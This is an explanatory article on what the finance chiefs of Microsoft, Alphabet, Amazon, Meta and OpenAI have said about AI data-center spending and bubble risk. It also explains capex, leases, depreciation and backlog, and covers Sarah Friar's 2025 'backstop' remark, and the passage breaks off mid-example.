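# What the finance chiefs of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have said about AI spending and the risk of a bubble

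## The finance chiefs and how data-center spending appears in company accounts

The industry calls Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta hyperscalers because they run data centers at very large scale. Since 2023, all four have spent fast-growing sums on buildings, servers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and the company planned $220 billion for 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly rents its computing and has signed very large contracts to do so. Investors and reporters have asked all five companies whether the AI spending is a bubble. Many of the answers have come from the chief financial officer (CFO), who runs a company's budget and accounts and deals with its shareholders.

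### The six finance chiefs

Amy Hood has been CFO of Microsoft since May 2013, the longest tenure of the six. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release still listed her as CFO on 28 October 2026. She runs the company's worldwide finance organization, including accounting, tax and investor relations.

Alphabet changed CFOs during the build-out. Ruth Porat became Google's CFO in May 2015 and Alphabet's later that year, when Google reorganized under that name. She also became president and chief investment officer in September 2023. Anat Ashkenazi, previously CFO of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, succeeded her as CFO on 31 July 2024, and Porat has since spoken as an investment executive. Porat was therefore responsible for Alphabet's spending forecasts until July 2024, and Ashkenazi has been responsible for them since.

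Brian Olsavsky became Amazon's chief financial officer (CFO) in June 2015, a succession Amazon (2014) had announced the previous September. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brian T. Olsavsky* (2025) lists tax, treasury, investor relations, internal audit and global real estate among his responsibilities. He was still CFO at the earnings call of 5 February 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's numbers need careful attribution because Andy Jassy, the chief executive, often gives the headline spending forecast himself, as he did with the $220 billion figure.

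Susan Li joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2008 and became its CFO in November 2022. She was still speaking for the company about its results in October 2026, when she warned of further legal and regulatory risks, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

Sarah Friar became OpenAI's CFO in June 2024. She had been an analyst at Goldman Sachs, CFO of the payments company Square and chief executive of the neighborhood network Nextdoor.

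Each of the six finance chiefs sets the size of the data-center budget jointly with the chief executive and board. The CFO controls the financial plan behind the budget, how the company raises the money, and, subject to auditors' review, accounting estimates such as how many years a server will last.

Unlike the other four companies, OpenAI is private, so it publishes no quarterly accounts and holds no public earnings calls. Most of what the public knows of Friar's views comes from interviews, conference appearances and leaks from staff meetings. In August 2026 she told employees that the company would list its shares in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI had by then confidentially filed a prospectus for a listing.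 By 4 December, however, *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (CFi.CN, 2026) described the company as having no listing plan for now.

Hyperscalers buy and own their servers, while OpenAI mostly signs compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. The buyer often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. According to 赵's *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*, Friar said on a podcast in September 2026 that her team spends much of its effort on what the company will need between 2030 and 2035, and has to pay for it today. Very little of that appears as capital spending in OpenAI's accounts. It appears in its suppliers' accounts, both as the hardware they buy and as the revenue they expect.

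### Capex, leases and cash

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets lasting more than a year, such as buildings, servers and chips. The companies publicly forecast figures like next year's capex, and these forecasts are called guidance. They usually give guidance on the earnings call, a quarterly conference call on which executives read prepared remarks and then take questions from analysts at banks and research firms. Microsoft's written results for July to September 2026, for example, contain no forecast and refer the reader to the call. Transcripts of the calls are therefore the main record of what CFOs predicted.

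Capex sounds like a single number, and in practice it isn't. The quarter from April to June 2026 at Microsoft, the last of its fiscal year, makes a good worked case. On the call of 29 July, the transcript of which Microsoft (2026) published, Hood reported capex of $41 billion. That included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-center sites. Cash paid for property and equipment was $35.8 billion. (Taking the leases out of $41 billion leaves $35.4 billion. Hood did not explain the remaining gap; rounding, and the lag between receiving equipment and paying for it, could easily account for it.) Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion of cash over the same three months. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus cash paid for property and equipment:

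$55.4 billion − $35.8 billion = $19.6 billion

Subtracting the headline capex instead would give $14.4 billion, making Microsoft appear to have much less cash left over than it reported.

The difference comes from leases. A finance lease is a rental contract that is in effect a purchase, for instance because it runs for most of the asset's life. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex but not operating leases, although both commit it to years of payments. Rent on an operating lease comes out of cash from operations, and Hood mentioned rising operating lease payments as a drag on that figure. Repayments of principal under a finance lease count as financing, like loan repayments, so they do not reduce free cash flow as defined above.

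Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on an estimate of how long the asset will last. Companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers three quarters or more of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease on a new building covers the building's whole life if the company assumes it will last 15 years, but only 60 percent if the company assumes 25 years, in which case the lease can be classified as an operating lease. Microsoft's decision to assume longer building lives from July 2026 lowered its reported capex in this way.

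The hyperscalers define capex differently. Meta's capex includes the principal it repays on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) noted, so a leased building enters Meta's figure gradually, whereas Microsoft counts it when the lease begins. Amazon (2026) calculates free cash flow by subtracting purchases of property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives, from operating cash flow. In the twelve months to September 2026, its operations produced $168.3 billion and free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, which implies net purchases of about $210.7 billion. Amazon's $220 billion capex plan also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio points out. A table that ranks the companies by "AI capex" therefore usually compares figures that do not quite match. Comparing one company's figures over time is safer, as long as the company has not changed its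 definitions or estimates.

Microsoft also splits its capex by how long the assets last. Short-lived assets made up roughly two thirds of the $41 billion and are mainly processors, including general-purpose CPUs and the GPUs that do most AI work. Long-lived assets are land and buildings. The split matters for the bubble question because a building can stand empty for several years and still find tenants, while an unused chip loses value.

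Remaining performance obligation (RPO), also called backlog, is contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognized. Microsoft's commercial RPO was $678 billion at the end of June 2026 and $677 billion three months later. Hood expected about 30 percent of the June figure to become revenue within twelve months. CFOs cite backlog as evidence that customers have already reserved the capacity under construction. It is better evidence than a sales forecast because it is based on signed contracts, but the revenue still depends on customers' ability to pay. Microsoft's backlog includes OpenAI's compute commitments. The June figure was up 84 percent on a year earlier, or 25 percent excluding OpenAI. Hood added that all of the growth since the previous quarter came from customers other than the developers of frontier AI models.

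### Depreciation

A company's cash falls when it pays for a server, but its profit falls gradually through depreciation. This yearly charge spreads the server's cost over its useful life, the number of years the company assumes it will use the server. For Microsoft's fiscal year to June 2026, S&P Global (2026) recorded net income of $133.7 billion but free cash flow of $67.0 billion, with capex of $145.3 billion including leases. Much of the gap between income and cash flow is the cost of equipment that Microsoft has paid for but not yet charged against profit.

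The usual method is the straight line:

yearly depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to have no resale value when it retires them. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, it records an expense of $10 billion a year. Over five years the expense is $12 billion a year, and over three years it is $20 billion. Suppose also that the servers bring in $18 billion a year for six years, after electricity and other running costs. The table gives the profit before tax, in billions of dollars, under each assumption.

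| Assumed life | Yearly charge | Profit in each of years 1 to 3 | Profit in each of years 4 and 5 | Profit in year 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| 5 years | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| 3 years | 20 | −2 | 18 | 18 | 48 |

The company pays the same $60 billion in every row and ends with the same total profit, so only the timing of the profit differs. That timing can matter a lot to shareholders, because a company that buys more servers every year always has new servers in their early years, when a longer assumed life raises reported profit.

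All of this assumes that the servers earn money for six years. If newer chips make them worthless after three, they will have brought in $54 billion against a cost of $60 billion, a loss of $6 billion under any depreciation schedule. A company that had assumed six years would have reported a profit of $8 billion a year for three years and would then have to write off the remaining $30 billion at once. The dispute over server lives that began in autumn 2025 was about whether the hyperscalers were heading for a similar outcome.

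### What "bubble" can mean

"AI bubble" is shorthand for the claim that investment in AI, or the price of AI shares, exceeds what future earnings can support. People use the term for at least three separate claims, and a CFO can answer one of them well while leaving the others unanswered.

On earnings calls, CFOs most often face the claim that the industry is building too much capacity. The evidence on this comes from how full the data centers are, what customers pay and how long the chips generate revenue. In July 2026, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. She replied that demand exceeded supply, that most capex now went to processors with short lead times, and that if demand changed "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component". She also said that Microsoft could delay much of its construction and that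 its customers were spread across many industries and regions. Her answer is reasonable for orders Microsoft has not yet placed, but weaker for processors already installed, which depreciate whether or not anyone rents them.

A company's shares can cost more than its future profits will justify even if its data centers are full and its customers are satisfied. On 29 October 2026 Amazon reported the fastest growth in nearly five years at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, but its shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading, with investors worried about cash among other things. Hood's point about short lead times has no bearing on whether Microsoft's shares are too expensive, and CFOs seldom volunteer a view on that. OpenAI has no daily share price, and its valuation comes from funding rounds. CFi.CN reported in December 2026 that the company had lowered its target valuation for the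 latest round to $1.25 trillion.

Another claim is that the financing would fail if growth slowed. This could happen even if the capacity is useful and the shares are fairly priced, because the risk depends on who owes money to whom and when it is due. A hyperscaler whose capex exceeds its cash from operations has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Meta was planning a new class of non-voting stock to raise cash, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI depends much more on outside investors, and its suppliers build partly because of its commitments. If it could not raise its next round, part of the suppliers' backlog would be in doubt. In this context, a backstop is a promise by a third party, such as a government, to cover a debt if the borrower cannot.

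### What the law does for a forecast

CFOs have a financial interest in how investors see their companies' spending. Shares make up much of their pay, and a CFO who called her own company's spending a bubble would probably lower its share price and raise its borrowing costs. But US securities law forbids false or misleading statements that matter to investors, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the CFO of a listed company to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. A figure such as the $35.8 billion that Microsoft paid in cash for property and equipment therefore deserves a good deal of trust.

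Investors have much weaker legal protection when it comes to forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labeled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove the speaker knew it was false. This is why every earnings call opens with a disclaimer. Microsoft's warns that results could differ materially and disclaims any duty to update the forecasts. Amazon's, in February 2026, confined management's views to "as of today". A CFO can be punished for lying about what she expects, but sincere optimism is legal even if it proves wrong.

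Only some of these rules apply to OpenAI. The ban on fraud covers sales of private shares too, but Friar does not certify public quarterly reports, and the legal protection for forecasts does not cover companies that do not file such reports. Her figures are also harder to check because OpenAI does not publish accounts to compare them with.

Capex guidance is a forecast of a company's own spending, so the company can usually meet it. Capex at or above guidance is evidence that the company was determined to spend and that chips were delivered, but it is weak evidence that customers wanted the capacity. The accuracy of statements about demand, returns and the useful life of a server depends on customers and the next generation of chips, which no CFO controls.

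## 2023 to October 2025: spending forecasts rise and demand exceeds capacity

In early 2023 Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were cutting costs, and three of the four expected capital expenditure to stay flat or fall. On 29 and 30 October 2025 all four raised their forecasts. The table gives each company's first and last forecast for each year and what it then spent, in billions of dollars. The figures come from call transcripts and results filings, and entries marked "implied" are sums of quarterly figures. Microsoft's fiscal years run from July to June, so its fiscal 2025 ended in June 2025.

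| Company and year | First forecast | Last forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fiscal 2023 | no annual figure | no annual figure | 32 |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | a rise every quarter (July 2023) | a large rise in the final quarter (April 2024) | 56 |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | above fiscal 2024 (July 2024) | about 88, implied (April 2025) | 88 |
| Alphabet, 2023 | in line with 2022 (February 2023) | a rise in the fourth quarter (October 2023) | 32 |
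| Alphabet, 2024 | "notably larger" than 2023 (January 2024) | about 51, implied (October 2024) | 53 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about 75 (February 2025) | 91 to 93 (October 2025) | 91 |
| Amazon, 2023 | just over 50 (July 2023) | about 50 (October 2023) | 48 |
| Amazon, 2024 | above 2023 (February 2024) | about 75 (October 2024, from Jassy) | 78 |
| Amazon, 2025 | about 105, implied (February 2025) | about 125 (October 2025) | 128 |
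| Meta, 2023 | 34 to 39 (October 2022) | 27 to 29 (October 2023) | 28 |
| Meta, 2024 | 30 to 35 (October 2023) | 38 to 40 (October 2024) | 39 |
| Meta, 2025 | 60 to 65 (January 2025) | 70 to 72 (October 2025) | 72 |

The last forecasts were close to actual spending, as expected with so little of the year left. The first forecasts for 2025 were too low, mostly because the companies later changed their plans. Alphabet and Amazon each spent about 22 percent more than they had first forecast.

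Over the two years, capital expenditure at every company rose to between 2.6 and 2.8 times its starting level. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon rent computing to outside customers under contract. Meta does not, but its spending grew almost as fast, so customer contracts can't fully explain the increases.

### Hood: build to meet demand

Hood bases her case for Microsoft's spending on contracts with customers. On the earnings call of 30 October 2024, she reported quarterly capex of $20 billion and a commercial backlog of $259 billion (Microsoft, 2024). About half of the cloud and AI spending went to long-lived assets, which she expected to support revenue for 15 years or more. The rest went mainly to servers, which Microsoft bought in response to what she called demand signals. Buildings and power have to come first because they take years to arrange.

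On that call Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked when capex would go back to growing no faster than cloud revenue. Hood compared the build-out to Microsoft's move into cloud computing a decade earlier. She said "you have to build to meet demand", and that capex growth then slows, revenue growth rises and the two rates move closer together, but she gave no date. A year later cloud revenue growth had risen from 22 to 26 percent. But quarterly capex had reached $34.9 billion, about 75 percent more than a year before, and its growth had barely slowed.

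Her forecasts of when the shortage would end did worse:

- In October 2024 she expected new supply in the first half of 2025 to bring capacity and demand closer together.
- In January 2025 she expected Microsoft to be roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June.
- In April she said that some shortages of AI capacity would last beyond June.
- In July she moved the date to December.
- In October 2025, according to the transcript from Microsoft (2025), she moved it to June 2026 at the earliest.

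"I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she said on the October 2025 call. Foley (2025) noted in *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings* that the quarter's capex also exceeded the $30 billion Microsoft had predicted in July.

In October 2024, the shortage was partly due to late supply. Hood lowered her growth forecast for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, mostly because AI capacity she had counted on was arriving late. By October 2025, stronger demand largely explained the continued shortage. Microsoft's backlog had grown 51 percent in a year, to $392 billion.

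She was much better at forecasting revenue. She had said Azure's growth would speed up in the first half of 2025 as capacity arrived, and it rose from 31 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 39 percent in the second quarter of 2025, excluding currency effects. Her mistake about the shortage was also less harmful than the opposite mistake would have been, because a company that runs short loses some sales, while one that overbuilds is left with idle chips.

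Hood reversed her spending forecast too. In July 2025 she expected capex to grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, when it grew about 58 percent. In October she said it would grow faster. S&P Global later recorded capex of $145.3 billion for fiscal 2026, which works out to growth of about 65 percent, in line with her October forecast.

### Porat: make room by cutting elsewhere

Alphabet's spending changed direction during Porat's last 18 months as CFO. According to Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, in February 2023 she expected that year's capex to be generally in line with 2022, with more money going to servers and data centers and much less to offices. Alphabet was cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time. An analyst asked how AI's computing needs would affect capex and margins. Porat agreed that AI needed more computing, but mainly described efforts to make it cheaper.

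Alphabet's restraint on capital spending lasted about half a year. Capex was $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2023, according to Fierce Network's *Is Google investing too much in data centers for AI?* (2024). It rose to $8 billion in the third quarter, and Porat said the timing of supplier payments had held that figure down, in remarks reproduced in MBI Deep Dives' *Alphabet 3Q'23 Update* (2023). In the fourth quarter it reached $11 billion. Analysts wondered whether something unusual had inflated the figure, and Porat told them it contained "no one-time item", according to Insider Monkey's *Alphabet Inc. (NASDAQ:GOOG) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

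In April 2024, during her final months as Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat forecast that capex in each remaining quarter of the year would be "roughly at or above" the first quarter's $12 billion, according to Alphabet's *2024 q1 earnings transcript* (2024). She declined to comment on 2025. Capex in all three quarters was in line with her forecast.

She argued that Alphabet could afford this through savings as much as through AI revenue. Higher capex would raise depreciation, so Alphabet would slow the growth of its other costs to "create capacity" for it. The company hired more slowly, merged teams, gave up office space and bargained harder with suppliers. Its operating margin rose from about 27 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024. The increase is weak evidence that the AI spending was paying off, since job cuts and fewer office charges would have lifted the margin anyway. Alphabet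 had also reduced depreciation from 2023 by assuming its servers would last longer.

Porat said that more computing made more products possible, and with them more ways to earn revenue, but she gave no figure or date for those returns.

On Porat's last call as Alphabet's CFO, in July 2024, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). People often repeat the line as if it were the company's financial guidance. Porat herself reported $13 billion of capex and left her forecast unchanged.

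### Ashkenazi: three forecasts for one year

On her first earnings call, in October 2024, Ashkenazi said that capex would rise in 2025 but with "likely not the same percent step-up" as in 2024, according to Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024). Capex rose about 63 percent in 2024. Her first forecast for 2025, $75 billion, implied a smaller rise of about 43 percent, but capex eventually rose about 74 percent.

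She attributed the increases mainly to cloud orders. In July 2025 she raised the forecast to $85 billion, citing more servers, the timing of their delivery and faster construction, "primarily to meet Cloud customer demand", according to Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025). Google Cloud's backlog grew from $106 billion at that time to $155 billion three months later, when she raised the forecast again, to between $91 billion and $93 billion. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) she also extended her forecast of the shortage through 2026.

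She was more open than most about the cost. In February 2025 she warned that depreciation, which had grown 28 percent in 2024, would grow faster in 2025, according to Alphabet's *2024 q4 earnings transcript*. It grew 35 percent in the second quarter, 41 percent in the third and 38 percent over the full year, reaching $21.1 billion, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Capex exceeded depreciation by about $70 billion that year, so most of the spending had yet to be deducted from profit.

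Alphabet could still pay for its capital spending from its own operations. Free cash flow stayed almost level, at $69 billion in 2023, $72.8 billion in 2024 and $73.3 billion in 2025, while capex nearly tripled. Search advertising and the growing cloud business brought in enough extra cash to cover the increase.

In February 2025 the MoffettNathanson analyst Michael Nathanson asked Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, how she would know whether $75 billion was the right amount to spend. She described a strict internal process for allocating capacity and said that Alphabet could move computing between Search, its AI lab Google DeepMind and cloud customers. That flexibility protects Alphabet if one of the three disappoints, but not if all of them do. In October he asked what early signs gave her confidence in the returns. She pointed to billions of dollars of quarterly AI revenue in the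 cloud business and again to a "rigorous" process for estimating returns. She did not give a minimum return that projects had to meet, so outsiders could not check whether they were meeting it.

### Olsavsky: spend on the cloud first, collect later

Amazon's capex fell in 2023, from about $59 billion to $48 billion, because the company had built too many warehouses during the pandemic. Olsavsky said at the time that cuts to warehouses and transport were partly hiding higher spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS). From February 2024 he forecast that capex would rise, mainly because of AWS and generative AI.

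Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, usually gave a quarterly spending figure from which analysts could estimate the annual total. In February 2025 he described the previous quarter's $26.3 billion as a fair guide to the quarterly rate for 2025, which implied about $105 billion for the year. In July he used the second quarter's $31.4 billion as the guide to the rest of the year, and in October he gave a full-year figure of about $125 billion. Each time he named AWS as the main use of the money, and during 2025 he also began to mention Trainium, a chip that Amazon designs for AI work. Amazon's own chips cost it less than comparable chips from Nvidia. If Amazon can supply the same computing for less capital, it needs less revenue to earn a given return.

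Olsavsky said the least about when the returns would come. He said the investments would support growth for many years and earn strong returns on capital over the long term. AWS revenue grew 13 percent in 2023, 19 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but capex was growing several times as fast. Amazon's total capex in 2025, including warehouses, was about equal to AWS's entire revenue of roughly $129 billion. The spending strained Amazon's cash flow earlier than Alphabet's. Amazon's free cash flow fell to $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025, from $47.7 billion a year before.

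### Li: returns without cloud customers

Li had the hardest case to make because Meta sells advertising and had no cloud business, so she could not point to a backlog of customers waiting for computing. In February 2023 she lowered that year's spending forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion as Meta switched to a cheaper data-center design. Meta ended up spending less than that.

On 24 April 2024 she raised the 2024 capex forecast from $30-37 billion to $35-40 billion and said that capex would grow again in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said on the same call that new AI products would take years to make much money. Meta's shares fell almost 11 percent the next day, although the company had just reported revenue growth of 27 percent. A cautious revenue forecast contributed to the fall.

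Alphabet reported a 91 percent jump in capex one day after Meta's call, and its shares rose about 10 percent. Business Day's *Alphabet beats revenue and profit forecasts on ads and cloud* (2024) later described the capex increase as alarming to investors, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the shares. Alphabet also announced its first dividend, which may explain part of that rise, so the comparison with Meta is imperfect. Still, investors seem to have been more willing to accept AI spending from a company that could charge customers for it.

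Li's answer, given most fully in July 2024, was to divide the spending in two. One part improved the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. She said Meta could measure the returns on this part because better recommendations kept people on its apps longer and made advertisements work better. The other part went to generative AI, such as chatbots, from which she expected no meaningful revenue in 2024. Later advertising results supported her claim about the first part, though they do not show that chatbots will be profitable. In July 2025 Meta reported that a new advertising model had produced about 5 percent more purchases and other responses on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook.

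Li also defended building ahead of need. Meta prepared data-center sites to different stages of completion, so that it could expand quickly if demand appeared without committing to the full cost in advance. In effect, Meta was paying for the option to expand, which costs little while a site consists of land and a power connection but much more once it holds chips. Meta could also move servers from training generative models to ranking posts.

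By April 2025 she too was describing a shortage, with teams inside Meta asking for more computing than the company could supply. This is weaker evidence of demand than customers waiting for capacity at a cloud company, because Meta's engineers don't pay for what they request.

In June 2025 Meta reorganized its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg made superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, the company's goal. Li told investors in July that having enough computing would be central to Meta's largest opportunities. She had already raised her forecast for 2025 spending to between $64 billion and $72 billion in April, so the new goal explains only a little of that year's total. Its main effect was on the plans for 2026. When Li said in October that spending would grow by notably more dollars in 2026 than in 2025, Meta's shares again fell about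 11 percent.

### What a capacity shortage can prove

By 2025 all four companies were saying that they needed more computing capacity than they had. Part of that claim can be tested. If a lack of data centers was holding cloud revenue back, revenue should have grown faster when new ones opened, and it did. Google Cloud's growth slipped from 35 to 30 percent at the end of 2024, which Ashkenazi attributed to a strong quarter a year earlier and a lack of capacity. By the end of 2025 it was 48 percent. Over those two years the business's operating margin rose from 9 to 30 percent. Margins would not normally rise like that at a company cutting prices to fill empty data centers, although Google Cloud's margin also depends on how long Google assumes its servers will last.

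The companies were selling their existing capacity at a profit, but they were spending on capacity that had not yet been built. In July 2025 an analyst asked Pichai how Alphabet could add $10 billion to its capex and still expect a shortage, and he replied that the additional investment would "play out in future years". A data center that a company orders while capacity is short will open later, in whatever market exists then, alongside those its rivals ordered during the same shortage. Property developers have overbuilt this way many times, starting new buildings while existing ones were full.

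In October 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Microsoft was turning away companies that wanted to rent chips to train models, many of them spending venture capital, and was serving "real demand" from businesses instead. A year later Microsoft's new commercial bookings had more than doubled, and Hood listed OpenAI's commitments first among the causes. Those figures did not yet include another $250 billion that OpenAI then committed. OpenAI was also losing a great deal of money, and Foley reported that Microsoft's share of the losses had reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion that quarter. OpenAI had also become a Google Cloud customer by then, so the backlogs of two hyperscalers depended partly on OpenAI's ability to raise money.

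In October 2025, Mark Murphy of JPMorgan asked how Microsoft judged whether young AI companies could honor contracts worth perhaps 20 times their current revenue. Hood answered that Microsoft waits to install the chips until a contract's delivery dates approach, which gives it time to check on the customer. This protects Microsoft only if the customer fails before the chips are running.

Hood's other reply was probably the best any of the CFOs gave. She told Brent Thill of Jefferies that customers do not use computing unless they get value from it, and that they evidently meant to use what was in the backlog soon, because its average duration was only about two years. But that average left out the new $250 billion. In October 2024 she had expected about 40 percent of the backlog to become revenue within twelve months. By June 2026 the figure was about 30 percent, so more of the demand had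 moved into later years, where it is less certain.

The most direct evidence would be what businesses and consumers pay for AI products, minus the share that AI developers and software companies keep. Disclosures about this were limited. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that its Copilot assistants had 150 million monthly users, but Foley noted that the company still gave no sales figures for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version it sells to offices.

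## Autumn 2025: the bubble question, OpenAI's backstop remark and server depreciation

On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 October 2025, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked Hood whether the technology industry could earn enough to justify all the AI investment under way, "or, frankly, are we in a bubble?" He called this the number one question he got from investors. He also asked what she would watch to make sure Microsoft was not overbuilding.

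Hood spoke only for Microsoft and did not give a view on the industry. According to Microsoft's transcript, she said the company generally buys short-lived assets, mainly chips, to match the actual or expected length of its customers' contracts. Revenue from a contract and depreciation on the chips used for it should then end at about the same time. She expected buildings to last 15 to 20 years and said she had "very high" confidence that Microsoft would need all of them.

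### Testing Hood's matching argument

Microsoft's backlog had an average duration of about two years, but the company depreciates servers over six years. Moerdler raised this gap on the next call, in January 2026, when the average was two and a half years. Hood replied that the average mixed shorter contracts for office software with longer ones for Azure. She said customers had already contracted for many of the new GPUs for most of their useful life, and some of the largest customers had contracted for their entire useful life.

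If that is right, a better chip arriving in 2028 is mostly the customer's problem, because the customer has to keep paying for the old one, but Microsoft depends on the customer being able to pay. On the same call, according to Microsoft's transcript, Hood disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion. When Brent Thill of Jefferies asked how durable that part was, she pointed to the other 55 percent, which had grown 28 percent in a year, and called OpenAI "a great partnership", but did not explain how OpenAI would pay. Microsoft subtracts reserves from the backlog it reports, so it had made some allowance for trouble, but Hood did not say how much.

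The argument also does not cover chips that Microsoft uses itself. Azure reported growth of 39 percent, and Hood said it would have grown more than 40 percent if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Some of those GPUs went to Microsoft's Copilot assistants and its researchers. Copilot subscriptions bring in revenue, but no customer has signed up to rent those chips for six years.

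Microsoft's current revenue depends much less on AI developers than its backlog does. Microsoft says nearly 90 percent of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in the fiscal year to June 2026 came from customers other than the companies building frontier models. A default by OpenAI would therefore mostly reduce Microsoft's future revenue and the value of the chips it has bought to earn that revenue.

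### What the other hyperscalers' CFOs said

Analysts asked Ashkenazi about Alphabet's returns and costs, and Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked where she would find savings to offset rising depreciation. She listed slower hiring, less office space, more efficient data centers and internal use of AI, which Alphabet said was generating nearly half of its new code. These savings would protect the profit margin, and Alphabet would need them whether or not the new data centers were fully used.

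Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Li which early results gave her confidence in the return on Meta's spending. She had good evidence for advertising, where purchases and other responses, weighted by their value to advertisers, were growing faster than the number of ads shown. But she said that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which had little revenue, accounted for the fastest growth in computing needs. When Anmuth asked about the effect on cash flow, she said she had no specific targets to share. Her priority was to have enough computing capacity, and she saw "option value" in capacity that Meta might need in 2027 and 2028.

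Zuckerberg, rather than Li, discussed overbuilding on that call. He said Meta could use spare computing to improve its recommendations and ads or sell it to outsiders (Meta, 2025). In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years early, taken some losses and grown into the capacity. But Meta expects to use a server for five and a half years, so two idle years would take up more than a third of its life.

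Nobody asks Olsavsky about a bubble in Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He speaks only in the prepared remarks, and Jassy answers every analyst's question. In those remarks, Olsavsky told investors that Amazon's quarterly net income of $21.2 billion included a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that the gain was unrelated to Amazon's ongoing operations. Anthropic is also a major customer for Amazon's Trainium chips. Alphabet booked $12.8 billion of other income that quarter, mainly from unrealized gains on stakes in private companies. Three months later, a gain on OpenAI also lifted Microsoft's profit. Higher private valuations of AI companies were therefore raising the reported profits of their suppliers. Operating income excludes these gains, so it is the safer figure for judging whether the spending pays off.

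### Friar and the backstop

By early November 2025 OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Altman said that week that OpenAI would end 2025 with annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) above $20 billion.

Asked about a bubble at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in California on 5 November, Friar said the market worried too much about one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025) quotes her as saying "I don't think there's enough exuberance about AI" when she considered its practical uses. AI's usefulness addresses doubts about demand, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI could finance its commitments, which also came up in the interview.

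Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government "backstop"* (2025) transcribes the exchange. Friar said that to finance chips, OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even" governments. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, she said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would cut the cost of borrowing and raise the amount OpenAI could borrow. The interviewer asked, "So some federal backstop for chip investment?" and Friar answered, "Exactly." When asked whether anything concrete was in the works, she said no.

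Within hours she posted a correction on LinkedIn. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Tom's Hardware. She said she had meant that government and the private sector both had to play their part in building up American industry.

On 6 November David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He added that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Dataconomy reported that Altman's statement came after this. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He said that if OpenAI failed, other companies would keep serving customers.

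Altman made an exception for U.S. chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. He also argued that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk to OpenAI than having too much, according to CIOL (2025). Pichai had made a similar argument for Alphabet in 2024, but Alphabet could pay for a mistake out of its advertising profits.

### What a guarantee would have changed

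A company that borrows to buy chips usually offers the chips as security. Because chips lose value quickly, lenders lend only part of the price and charge a high interest rate. If the government guarantees the loan, the lender can largely ignore the borrower's prospects and the chips' resale value.

Suppose a company borrows to buy $10 billion of chips. It defaults before repaying any of the loan, and the chips then sell for $4 billion. The loan terms below are hypothetical, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

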